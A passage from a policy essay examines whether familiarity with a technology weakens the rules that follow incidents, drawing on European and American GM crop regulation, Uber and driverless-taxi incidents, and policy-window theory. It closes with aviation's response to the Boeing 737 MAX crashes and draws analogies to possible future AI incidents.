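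Shoppers also saw no benefit, since the new traits saved farmers work and money but made the food neither tastier nor noticeably cheaper. Europeans were willing to buy GM products when they could see a benefit. From February 1996, two British supermarket chains sold clearly labelled tins of GM tomato paste for less than ordinary paste, and customers bought about 1.8 million of them before the shops withdrew the product in 1999. GM microbes also make most of the world's insulin. Diabetics in Europe inject it without much protest and, like childless couples hoping for IVF, can see exactly what they gain.

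Europe had campaigners ready to make the case against the technology. According to Mohorčich, critics of biotechnology had been holding international conferences and sharing ideas since the 1980s. Many objected to corporate control of food or to violating the sanctity of nature, which safety studies could not have addressed. But the United States had such campaigners too, and their arguments hardly showed up in polls before the late 1990s, so organized opposition alone can't explain why Europe resisted the crops.

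Heavy press coverage followed. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that rats had suffered stunted growth after eating GM potatoes. The potatoes were experimental and had never been sold. Pusztai's institute suspended him within days. In February 1999 a group of scientists defended him publicly, and newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein foods" for weeks. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work that year and judged it too flawed to support any conclusion.

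The amount of coverage may matter more than its tone. George Gaskell, a social psychologist, compared coverage and opinion in different countries up to 1996. According to Mohorčich's summary, larger increases in coverage were followed by larger increases in negative attitudes, while negative coverage did not predict negative attitudes. European newspapers were no more hostile than American ones. On this account, frequently reading about GM food was enough to make people suspect a problem, much as years of argument over an incinerator that did not exist worried residents of La Porte. Campaigning could also have increased both the coverage and the worry, and comparing countries can't rule that out.

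Support rose in Britain and Austria between 1999 and 2002, when the moratorium on new approvals was in force and intense press coverage had subsided, then fell in both countries by 2005. This fits the idea that opinion follows controversy, but five surveys are too few to settle the question, and support in Italy moved in the opposite direction in both periods.

Retailers responded to the worry by dropping GM ingredients. In March 1998 the British supermarket chain Iceland announced that it would remove them from its own-brand food, and almost every large supermarket chain and food manufacturer in western Europe followed. Mohorčich attributes the speed of this change to the structure of the supply chain, in which each business depends on the one that buys from it. A supermarket that refuses GM ingredients forces its manufacturers to refuse them, and the manufacturers then put pressure on grain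 traders. Campaigners needed to persuade only a few supermarkets, and each supermarket could see that its rivals might gain by moving first.

### Why Americans ate GM food without noticing

In the United States, GM crops mostly reached people as soybean oil, corn syrup, starch and animal feed. The packaging didn't mention them, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had decided in 1992 to treat GM foods like any others and require no special label. Industry groups estimated that around 70% of processed foods in American supermarkets contained GM ingredients. Yet in the Pew Initiative's 2006 poll, only 26% of Americans thought they had ever eaten GM food, and 60% thought they had not. A Rutgers University survey found the same 26% in 2013.

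For commercial reasons, American companies dropped the GM foods that shoppers would notice most, those eaten directly, and kept the ones used in other products. The first of these noticeable foods on sale was the Flavr Savr tomato in 1994, which its maker, Calgene, labelled openly and explained in brochures. Demand held up, but Calgene could not grow and ship the tomatoes cheaply enough to make a profit. Farms also grew a GM potato until fast-food and catering companies told growers that they feared campaigns about their chips.

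People who use a technology without knowing it don't become familiar with it. If they don't know that their salad dressing contains GM soybean oil, they can't treat years of eating it without incident as evidence that it is safe. In the model of accident rates used earlier, with a starting belief of one accident per decade, a person aware of ten quiet years would raise their estimate from 0.05 to 0.10 accidents a year after an accident. A person unaware of those years would raise it from 0.10 to 0.20. Ten years of unnoticed use should therefore leave the public about as easy to alarm as it was at the start.

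Americans therefore provide little evidence that people worry less about a risk as they get used to it, because their calm came from not knowing that they were eating GM food. Europeans who refuse GM food are in a similar position with meat. Europe imports tens of millions of tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, mostly GM, to feed its animals, and EU law does not require a label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs.

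Learning that food is genetically modified can increase or reduce opposition to it. European shoppers felt that exporters had imposed the 1996 soybeans on them. In Vermont, which briefly required labels in 2016, Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition to GM food fell by about 19% compared with the rest of the country. The labels may have given people a sense of control. Mohorčich cites a finding that consumers in places with mandatory labels are more critical of the technology, but places with critical consumers are also more likely to pass labelling laws. The Vermont study measured opinion before and after the labels appeared, so it is better evidence of the effect of labelling, though it covers one small state for a short time.

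### Strict rules without an injury

Sources disagree about whether the European moratorium began in 1998 or 1999 because no law created it. In 1998 the EU approved its last GM crops before the moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The Commission, the EU's executive, could have tried to override them. It had approved a GM maize in January 1997 without the support of most governments, but after the declaration it stopped trying to overrule them.

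No European had suffered a demonstrated injury from GM food. In 2016, after two more decades of consumption, a review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than other foods. But BSE, which killed nearly 180 people in Britain, increased suspicion of GM food, even though the two were unrelated. Kasperson and colleagues had listed suspicion of unrelated technologies among the later effects of an accident.

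Two regulations adopted in 2003 set out the new rules, which applied from April 2004. Companies now had to label any food made from a GM crop, even an oil or syrup with no detectable trace of the altered genes. Accidental traces of approved crops needed no label if they were below 0.9% of an ingredient. Businesses had to keep records so that officials could follow a GM product back through the supply chain. EFSA, which the EU had set up in 2002 after the food scandals, took over risk assessment. In May 2004 the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import, which ended the formal deadlock.

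Planting changed little, and Mohorčich notes that the only other crop approved for it was a potato grown for its starch, whose 2010 approval a court annulled in 2013. Europe's response included binding rules and new institutions of the kind that count as corrective policy, except that there was no GM accident for them to correct. So fear is enough to produce strict regulation if governments are willing to act on it, even without a warning shot in the technology itself.

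### StarLink

The United States did have an incident, involving an insect-resistant maize called StarLink. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the maize, made by Aventis, for animal feed but not for human food. It contained a protein, Cry9C, that broke down slowly in digestion tests, as many food allergens do. Farmers planted StarLink on less than half of one percent of American maize acres. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found traces of it in taco shells sold in supermarkets.

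Kraft, which sold the shells, recalled them within days, and other companies recalled nearly 300 products. Aventis gave up its licence to sell the seed that October, and the government helped buy back the crop and the remaining seed. Japan and South Korea, two of the largest buyers of American maize, cut their purchases.

Dozens of people told the FDA they had had reactions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified 28 whose symptoms could have been allergic, and 17 of them gave usable blood samples. None had antibodies to Cry9C, but with so few people tested, up to about 16% of such people could still have had a real reaction. Scientists advising the EPA also doubted that the blood test was sensitive enough to settle the question. StarLink probably hurt nobody, but it showed that American grain handlers could not keep an unapproved variety out of food.

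Under the signal value argument, that second point should have worried people, because if a crop grown on so few acres could reach supermarket shelves, a more dangerous one could too. In March 2001 the EPA announced that it would no longer approve a crop for feed alone, a corrective policy aimed directly at the cause. Europe adopted the same remedy in its 2003 rules, which require a crop likely to end up as both food and feed to be approved for both.

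The United States did not make the broader changes that Europe did. Congress did not pass a labelling law until 2016, and companies did not have to comply until 2022. In January 2001 the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it before selling a new GM food, but it had announced the plan before the StarLink discovery and never completed it. Public opinion seems to have changed little. The share of Americans who said insect resistance would make them more likely to buy a food was higher in 2001 than in 1999.

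The absence of any confirmed illness and the fast recall are a simpler explanation for this calm than familiarity after four years of GM food, since most Americans did not know they had been eating it. A narrow response was also reasonable because the fault was narrow. The StarLink incident was a breach of an existing licence, and the EPA could fix the licensing rule without waiting for voters or Congress.

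### What Europe changed in 2026

In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 GM law covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that eases the rules for some of these plants. According to the European Commission, the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover all such plants until then.

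The law covers targeted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's own genes without inserting material from another species, and cisgenesis, which adds genes from a plant that could crossbreed with it. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes two categories of these plants. Category 1 plants have changes that could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. After a check that they qualify, the law treats them like conventional plants, though seed packets must identify them and organic farmers may not use them. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, an authorization and a GM label. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay entirely under the old law.

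Plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide can't enter category 1, an exclusion the European Parliament requested, according to its announcement in Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. American farmers have planted crops with these two traits since 1996. Thirty years after the first shipments, Europe has loosened its rules for a different kind of plant but kept them for the kind that caused the dispute.

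Europeans had already made a similar distinction. In the 2010 survey, 55% supported apples with a disease-resistance gene from wild crab apples, while 33% supported apples given such a gene from a bacterium or an animal. Familiarity can't explain the new law, since in 2025 only 37% of people had heard of new biotechnology such as genome editing in food production. The Commission justified the change by citing the methods' greater precision and the competitiveness of European farming.

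The law already faces court challenges. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, reports two cases that the EU courts published on 23 September 2026. The Slovak government brought one, and a German organic breeding association and others brought the second. When the Slovak government approved its case, Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026) quoted Prime Minister Robert Fico as worried about how modified foods might affect people's health.

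### Trust, trade or institutions

Loss of trust is the most common explanation for the transatlantic split. It explains the timing in Britain well, but the differences between countries less well. Britain had by far the largest BSE epidemic, yet in 2010 its support for GM food was the highest of the 32 countries surveyed. Austria, which had found no BSE cases by 1996, was the most hostile country in that year's survey, with 69% opposed. Trust has also partly returned. In 2025, 69% of people in the EU said they trusted its institutions on food risks, but the rules for the 1996 crops had not changed. BSE probably made Europeans ready to believe the worst about the next food controversy, but did not determine how strongly each country reacted.

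American officials preferred to explain the moratorium as protectionism. American exporters said they were losing about $300 million a year in maize sales to Europe, and in 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, though it did not decide whether GM food was safe. Europe's imports partly support the protectionism explanation, because Europe shut out maize, which its own farmers could grow, and kept buying soybeans, which they could not grow enough of. But European companies such as Zeneca and Novartis had invested heavily in GM crops and lost a home market. Protecting farmers may explain why few governments fought the moratorium, but it can't explain why shoppers turned against the food.

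Institutions explain the difference in law better than public opinion does. In 2001, 58% of Americans opposed introducing GM foods, and in 2005, 57% of Europeans did, although the survey questions differed. Companies in the United States could sell GM food under existing law, so opponents had to persuade Congress to pass a new one. In the EU, each new crop needed approval in a process that involved national governments, and five of those governments were able to stop it. Green parties had also joined the governments of France in 1997 and Germany in 1998, which put opponents of GM crops in the cabinet.

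This also fits the StarLink case in the United States, where the agency already had authority over the licence and changed it within six months. On both continents, the body that could act without persuading anyone else got its way. Familiarity isn't needed to explain either outcome. GM crops also give a reason to be cautious about the argument's first link, because a technology can spread to nine-tenths of a country's fields while three-quarters of its people don't think they have ever used it.

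## Ride-sharing and driverless taxis: rules for a service people already use

Ride-sharing is a better test than GM food of how the public responds to something it has knowingly got used to, because people know when they are taking an Uber. Uber and its main American rival, Lyft, run apps that match passengers with drivers who use their own cars. Pew Research Center's *More Americans are using ride-hailing apps* reports that 15% of American adults had used such a service in late 2015, when a third had never heard of one. By the autumn of 2018, 36% had used one.

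Growth like this can weaken regulation even if nobody feels any safer. Banning a service before it exists takes nothing away from anyone, but once people use it to get to work, they will notice the loss, and they can vote. If half of those who had used ride-sharing would have objected to losing it, the objectors would have grown from about one adult in 13 in 2015 to more than one in six in 2018, even if nobody's view of the danger had changed. People who rely on chatbots for their work might object in the same way.

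This mechanism does not depend on the two links of the argument that concern fear. If it is strong, governments may respond weakly to an accident involving a widely used technology even when the public is alarmed.

### Growing too big to ban

Some companies have business plans that rely heavily on getting the law changed. Barry and Pollman call this "regulatory entrepreneurship" in their 2016 paper of that name, and their main example is Uber.

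Such a company first launches where the law is unclear or against it, and interprets the law in its own favour. If a taxi law seems to cover any paid ride, the company can argue that legislators did not have apps in mind. Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop from regulators in San Francisco, its first city. The company then grows as fast as it can, at a loss if necessary. At one point Uber cut fares by 25% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid its drivers the difference.

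When regulators do act, the company asks its users to object. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, Uber sent its customers there the contact details of the official responsible. Hundreds of them wrote, and the official spent the weekend answering. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. Uber had also hired a team of lobbyists, so the customers' messages may not fully explain the secretary's decision.

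Loyal users make a rule harder to pass, but rallying them against it does not always work twice. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car, and city hall received over 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan. In August 2018 the city council limited the number of ride-hailing cars, even though Uber had many more customers by then. Traffic had worsened, and several taxi and hired-car drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves.

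*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) defends these companies by arguing that they create overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. Voters can better judge a service they have tried than one they have only heard about. This is a good argument about price and convenience, which every passenger experiences, but it is weaker for rare crimes because most passengers will never experience one.

### Austin's vote on fingerprints

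In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, decided to require fingerprint checks on ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft wanted to keep their own name-based checks. According to the television station WTSP, a group backed by the two companies gathered 65,000 signatures in three weeks, which forced a public vote on repealing the rule.

Quartz's *Uber and Lyft have finally lost a game of political hardball* reports that the companies spent $8.7 million on the campaign, while their opponents raised $132,000 from about 500 contributions. That is about 66 times as much. CNN (2016) describes a barrage of mailers, advertisements, phone calls and text messages. Both companies also threatened to leave the city if they lost.

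Uber and Lyft lost the Proposition 1 vote in Austin on 7 May 2016 by 56% to 44%. Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016) puts turnout at about 17%, so fewer than 8% of eligible voters backed the companies. Both stopped service in the city the following Monday, though Uber had been operating for more than a year in Houston, which also required fingerprints. Smaller apps moved into Austin and said they complied with the fingerprint rule.

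People in Austin were used to ride-sharing and knew they might lose it, but most of those who voted still chose the stricter rule. The companies then won in the state legislature. On 29 May 2017 Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that replaced local rules with a state permit costing $5,000 a year. The law required annual criminal background checks but not fingerprints. The Texas Tribune reports that more than two-thirds of each chamber supported the law, that Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same day, and that 41 other states already had comprehensive ride-hailing laws.

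In a survey that the Pew Research Center (2016) published less than two weeks after the Austin vote, 70% of users said that the services used drivers they felt safe with, and 5% disagreed. As Begley reported in *Time*, 57% of users thought that the services should not have to follow the same rules as taxis, while 27% thought they should. But people who distrusted the drivers probably never became users, and one survey can't show whether experience had made users feel safer.

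### What serious incidents led to

On 31 December 2013 an Uber driver struck and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco. The driver had the app open and was waiting for a ride request. Three months earlier, California had issued the first state rules for ride-hailing companies, which required $1 million of insurance while a driver was providing the service. Uber maintained that a driver without a passenger was not providing the service.

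In March 2014 Uber voluntarily extended some cover to waiting drivers, but legislators wanted to make cover compulsory. Uber campaigned against their bill until they lowered the amount of cover it required. The governor signed it in September 2014, eight and a half months after the death, and it came into force in July 2015. The law counts as corrective policy, but it dealt with who pays after a crash and did nothing about the family's other complaint, that the app had distracted the driver.

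Sumagaysay (2026), in *Uber passed an insurance law in California*, reports that a 2025 state law cut the coverage Uber must carry for crashes caused by uninsured or underinsured drivers from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per incident. Uber had told legislators that the change would help consumers because insurance costs were rising. In May 2026 the campaign group Consumer Watchdog reported that Uber mostly insures itself through a subsidiary, and one legislator then questioned what the company had told the committee. Uber denied misleading anyone. The governor had signed the cut and a law letting drivers unionize as part of one bargain. There is no sign that fading public memory of Sofia Liu was the reason for the cut, though it may have made the cut easier.

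Delhi reacted much faster. On 5 December 2014 an Uber driver there raped a passenger. He had faced an earlier rape charge, and Uber had not obtained a police check on him. Three days after the attack the city banned Uber, and soon it banned other apps that lacked a taxi licence. Uber applied for a licence and resumed service on 23 January 2015, less than seven weeks after the ban. It voluntarily added a panic button and extra driver checks. Uber had operated in Delhi for only about a year, so the speed of the ban fits the idea that people react more strongly to incidents involving new technologies. But a gang rape on a Delhi bus two years earlier had caused protests across India, and the city's officials would have been under pressure whatever kind of vehicle the attacker drove.

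Evidence of sexual assault in ride-sharing accumulated slowly in the United States. Uber published its first safety report in December 2019 and two more by August 2024. The three reports covered 2017 to 2022 and included 12,522 reports of sexual assault in the five most serious categories. In August 2025 *The New York Times* reported, from sealed court records, that Uber had received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or misconduct in those years, about one every eight minutes. Uber replied that about three-quarters were less serious, such as comments on a passenger's appearance, and that there had been 6.3 billion trips. At that number of trips, there was about one report of any kind per 16,000 trips and one in the five most serious categories per 500,000.

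A passenger who rides twice a week would take about 150 years to reach 16,000 trips, so almost all passengers learn from experience that nothing happens. The students in Hertwig's study gave too little weight to rare events when they learned this way. The company can see all the trips, so how much the public learns depends on what the company publishes.

Lawmakers and regulators have made few binding changes. California's regulator fined Uber $59 million in 2020 for withholding data on assaults, then settled for about $9 million. After a man in South Carolina killed a student who had mistaken his car for her Uber, Congress passed a law named after her, but the version that took effect in January 2023 only ordered a study. In 2025 Colorado's legislature passed a bill requiring stricter driver checks, after one of its members said a Lyft driver had assaulted her. Uber said it might have to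 leave the state, and the governor vetoed the bill.

Victims have had more success in the courts, although Uber won the first trial, in a California state court in September 2025. Consumer Notice, a website that offers claimants free case reviews, reports in *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026) that plaintiffs won both federal trials held by October 2026. Uber settled the third federal case just before opening statements, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*. These cases are not corrective policy, because a verdict obliges Uber to pay one person and does not set rules for screening drivers. But with thousands of claims waiting, they may change the company's conduct more than a statute would.

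### Driverless cars

Uber tried its usual approach with self-driving cars and failed. In December 2016 it began offering self-driving rides in San Francisco, with an employee behind the wheel but without the test permit California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations within a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee in the driver's seat had been watching a television show on a phone. Uber stopped all its tests the next day, and eight days after the death Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there. Federal investigators later blamed the employee's inattention, Uber's poor safety culture and weak state oversight.

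Uber's first safety report lists 107 deaths in crashes connected with its ordinary American service in 2017 and 2018, and no state suspended that service over them. People may forgive a human driver more than a machine, but the fast reaction to the death involving Uber's self-driving test cars was reasonable. Those cars had covered only about 3 million miles. At the ordinary American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, they would have had about a 3% chance of killing anyone, so one death was good evidence that they were more dangerous than ordinary cars.

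The share of drivers too afraid to ride in a self-driving car also rose, from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, according to the American Automobile Association. But Arizona's response applied to only one company, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix that December.

California acted about as quickly against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023 state regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian there and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide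 two days later. General Motors gave up on the taxi business in December 2024.

Unfamiliarity may have made the public less patient with Cruise, but there were other reasons for the quick response. The department had issued the permits and could withdraw them without asking legislators. It accused Cruise of not showing it the video of the dragging, and Cruise later admitted filing a false report to federal regulators. A software fault is also a stronger sign of further danger than one driver's carelessness, because every car in the fleet runs the same software.

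Waymo met a milder response in 2025 and 2026. Its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025, less than a month after a case in Atlanta, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars for a software update. Schools in Austin reported further violations after the update. They had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding, and the company declined. The city could not force it to, because the state legislature had barred Texas cities from regulating driverless cars in 2017, the same year it overrode the fingerprint rule. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and regulators opened another investigation within a week. No state suspended Waymo in the weeks after these incidents.

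| Incident | Voluntary change | Binding change | Time to binding change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child killed, San Francisco, 2013 | Uber covers waiting drivers | California insurance law | 8½ months to signature, 18 to force |
| Passenger raped, Delhi, 2014 | Panic button, driver checks | City ban, with service back within seven weeks | 3 days |
| Pedestrian killed, Tempe, 2018 | Uber stops its tests | Arizona suspends Uber's tests | 8 days |
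| Pedestrian dragged, San Francisco, 2023 | Cruise stops nationwide | California suspends Cruise's permits | 22 days |
| School buses passed, 2025 | Waymo starts a recall | Federal investigation, no suspension | None by early 2026 |

(A recall is only partly voluntary. The company starts it, but federal law obliges a carmaker to report and fix a safety defect once it knows of one.)

Suspensions took days or weeks and the insurance law took months, whether or not the technology was familiar. A single official can withdraw a permit without the legislative majority that a new law needs.

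The mild response to Waymo might still be a case of normalization, since support for driverless taxis in San Francisco rose from about 44% in 2023 to about 67% in 2025 in polls by GrowSF, a local political group. But Cruise had left by then, and people had some evidence that the remaining cars were safe. Waymo's researchers estimate that in 127 million miles of driving, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have. If that estimate is even roughly right, San Franciscans had good reason to worry less about the cars.

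### Riders and everyone else

Most Americans have never ridden in a driverless car. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). It found that 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in one, and 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. Among people who had taken a driverless ride, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

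The gap is large, but it doesn't show how much riding changes people's minds. The percentages imply that about 30% of very comfortable people had taken a ride, compared with about 3% of everyone else. If riding had no effect, people who were comfortable beforehand would have to have been about nine times as likely to take a ride. That is quite possible, because nervous people avoid driverless taxis and most cities don't have them. Even among riders, fewer than half were very comfortable.

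Nationwide worry about driverless cars has not clearly fallen since driverless taxis arrived. UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes an analysis of a 2021 Pew survey in which 62% said they would probably or definitely not want to ride in one. Pew asked a different question in 2026, so the two figures don't prove a rise, but they give no sign of a fall. In the 2021 survey, 85% also expected ride-hailing and delivery drivers to lose their jobs to driverless cars, a worry that a smooth ride does not address.

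Using Uber may make people more willing to accept a driverless taxi. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, and found that people who used ride-sharing apps were more positive about driverless cars. They suggest that people who already let a stranger drive them find it easier to let a machine do it. But people were less willing to hand over tasks they were used to doing themselves, so being used to driving seems to have the opposite effect. These are comparisons between people at one time, so they have the same weakness as Pew's.

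### Lobbying or reliance

Perhaps ride-sharing rules are weak simply because Uber is a large company with good lobbyists. Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, studied Uber in American cities, state legislatures and courts, and describe a contest between elites that Uber has largely won. Customers and drivers had little power, and mattered mainly when Uber or the taxi industry took up their cause. Texas fits this description well, because a legislature that the companies had lobbied overrode Austin's voters.

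Culpepper and Thelen (2019) argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* that policymakers defer to companies such as Uber mainly because of the "tacit allegiance of consumers", and only secondarily because of lobbying and campaign money. In the Blavatnik School of Government's summary of their work, Culpepper explains that people come to rely on these services every day and can become formidable opponents of rules that threaten the services. On this account, customers don't have to campaign, because politicians anticipate their anger.

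Money alone isn't enough to protect a company from regulation. A 66-to-one spending advantage failed in Austin, although ride-hailing and delivery companies spent about $200 million in California in 2020 and persuaded voters to exempt them from a law treating drivers as employees. Cruise had General Motors behind it but lost its permits in 22 days, when few people depended on its cars. Public reliance alone isn't enough either, since New York passed its cap even though people there relied on ride-hailing. Uber's threat to leave Colorado drew on both money and reliance, because a lobbyist has to deliver such a threat, and it frightens a governor only if voters would miss the service.

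Organized interests have shaped recent events in California more than public fear or calm has. In September 2026, an arbitrator awarded $40 million to the parents of a 23-year-old woman who was killed by a vehicle after her Uber driver pulled over beside a highway, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026). The arbitrator rejected Uber's argument that it is only a technology platform. That June, a ballot measure on ride-hailing companies' liability had qualified for the November election. It would have made the companies common carriers, the legal category of taxis, buses and trains, which owe their passengers a higher standard of care, according to KPBS's *Rideshare liability measure qualifies for November ballot* (2026). MyNewsLA's *Rideshare Liability Measure Qualifies for State Ballot* (2026) reported that it also included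 requirements meant to prevent sexual misconduct. Two days after the measure qualified, Cortright (2026), in *Lawyers Reach Deal With Uber Ending Bid To Limit Their Payouts*, reported that Uber and the state's trial lawyers had settled their dispute over lawyers' fees and agreed on a new system that they called safe, fair and accountable. The deal needed the legislature's approval.

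## How an incident becomes a rule, and why AI incidents might not

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests eight days after one of the cars killed a pedestrian. California took more than eight months to pass an insurance law after an Uber driver killed a child. Both incidents had to go through the same five stages to produce a rule. First people notice the incident, and then someone establishes its cause. The public or officials come to see it as a sign that worse could follow. Someone with a proposal ready uses it to argue for a change, and a legislature or regulator enacts the change. The process can stop at any stage, and familiarity with the technology may make that more likely.

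### Policy windows and the attention cycle

John Kingdon developed the idea of the policy window from interviews in the late 1970s with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He argued that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Officials notice problems through statistics or disasters. Specialists work out proposals over years, often with no particular disaster in mind. Elections and the public mood change independently of both. A law becomes likely when a policy entrepreneur, someone who has been promoting a proposal and waiting for a chance, connects all three. The window closes when a key official leaves, another issue takes over, or people feel they have already dealt with the problem. A hearing or a company's pledge can therefore close the window without removing the cause of the problem.

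Kingdon found that crises influenced transport policy more than health policy. In a class paper on Kingdon's book, Mowl attributes this partly to how concentrated the harm is. A plane crash kills many people in one place, while most patients die one at a time. AI systems that harm their users one by one would be more like health care in this respect.

Researchers call disasters that open policy windows focusing events. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry, describes them as sudden, rare and harmful. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of them change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also draw in interest groups, which often try to expand the issue or contain it. Familiarity with a technology may help the groups that want to contain the issue, since an established technology usually has a trade association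 and many customers.

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 10 million gallons of oil. Birkland concludes that outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, while Three Mile Island, whose effects were intangible, led to less concrete results. Oil tankers had been familiar for decades by 1989, but that did not prevent a strong response.

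The amount of harm does not predict the response well either. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists a dozen events that activists have used to argue that a technology or industry is dangerous. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to a global treaty within two years, although the hole had not visibly killed anyone. COVID-19 killed millions and may have come from a laboratory, but AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on risky virus research. Because the list includes only events that people used as warnings, it can't show how often incidents fail to change policy.

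In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem usually rises and falls. At first only specialists care, though the problem may already be serious. Then the public discovers it, becomes alarmed and expects a quick solution. People next realize that a solution would require sacrifices, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Interest declines and settles at a low level, but any agencies created along the way usually survive. If most people use a technology, they will probably realize sooner what they would lose by restricting it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the theory and found that government organizations were most active during the peak of public concern or just after it.

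*A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (Igarashi, Okada and colleagues, 2022) measured how fast attention fades by tracking visits to Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, aviation accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. For all five, interest fell quickly at first and then slowly, with the change typically 10 or 11 days after the peak. The paper's median figures for aviation accidents imply that the fast-fading part of the interest halves about every day and a half, leaving about 4% of it after a week, while the slow-fading part loses about two-thirds between day 10 and day 300.

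García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and biases of online attention*, found that visits to encyclopedia articles about aircraft crashes fell off at the same speed however many people had died. The number of deaths affected only how many people read about a crash at first, and only for crashes that killed about 40 or more. These visits measure curiosity rather than worry, but they suggest how briefly the public pays attention. If interest in the Uber crash followed the same pattern, most of it had gone by the time Arizona suspended the tests, eight days after the death. California's insurance law took months, so someone had to keep working on it after public interest had faded.

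### How aviation turns crashes into rules

Aviation shows that strict rules can follow an accident even when people are thoroughly used to the technology. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents in the United States. It can't make rules, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can, must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. At each stage, these institutions do work that might otherwise depend on public alarm.

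| Stage | How familiarity can weaken it | What aviation has |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | A recurring fault stops being news | Airlines must report accidents and serious incidents |
| Blamed on a cause | People blame the user and overlook the design | Flight recorders and independent investigators |
| Read as a sign of worse | A long safe record makes an accident look like bad luck | Engineers estimate how often the fault will recur across a fleet |
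| Taken up | Users and industry defend a service they rely on | Investigators publish recommendations after each major inquiry |
| Enacted | Legislators fear voters who would lose the service | The FAA can ground a type of aircraft without asking Congress |

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. New flight software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Within ten days the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault, but let the planes keep flying. That December its analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. On 10 March 2019 the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the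 next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March, after most other countries.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about software that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA also gained more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf, and it can fine managers who put improper pressure on them. Public fear probably didn't sustain the issue for that long. Both crashes involved foreign airlines, and García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that English-language readers pay far less attention to such crashes than to those involving North American airlines. Airlines also carried a record number of passengers in the United States in 2019. Investigators, a House committee and the victims' families kept pursuing the issue.

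The same case shows how standing institutions can fail. After the first crash, the FAA had an alarming risk estimate and still did not ground the plane. Years of safe flying may have made the agency and Boeing too confident, which is closer to Vaughan's normalization of deviance than to the public becoming relaxed about risk. The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when it grounded 171 planes the day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, even though nobody had died.

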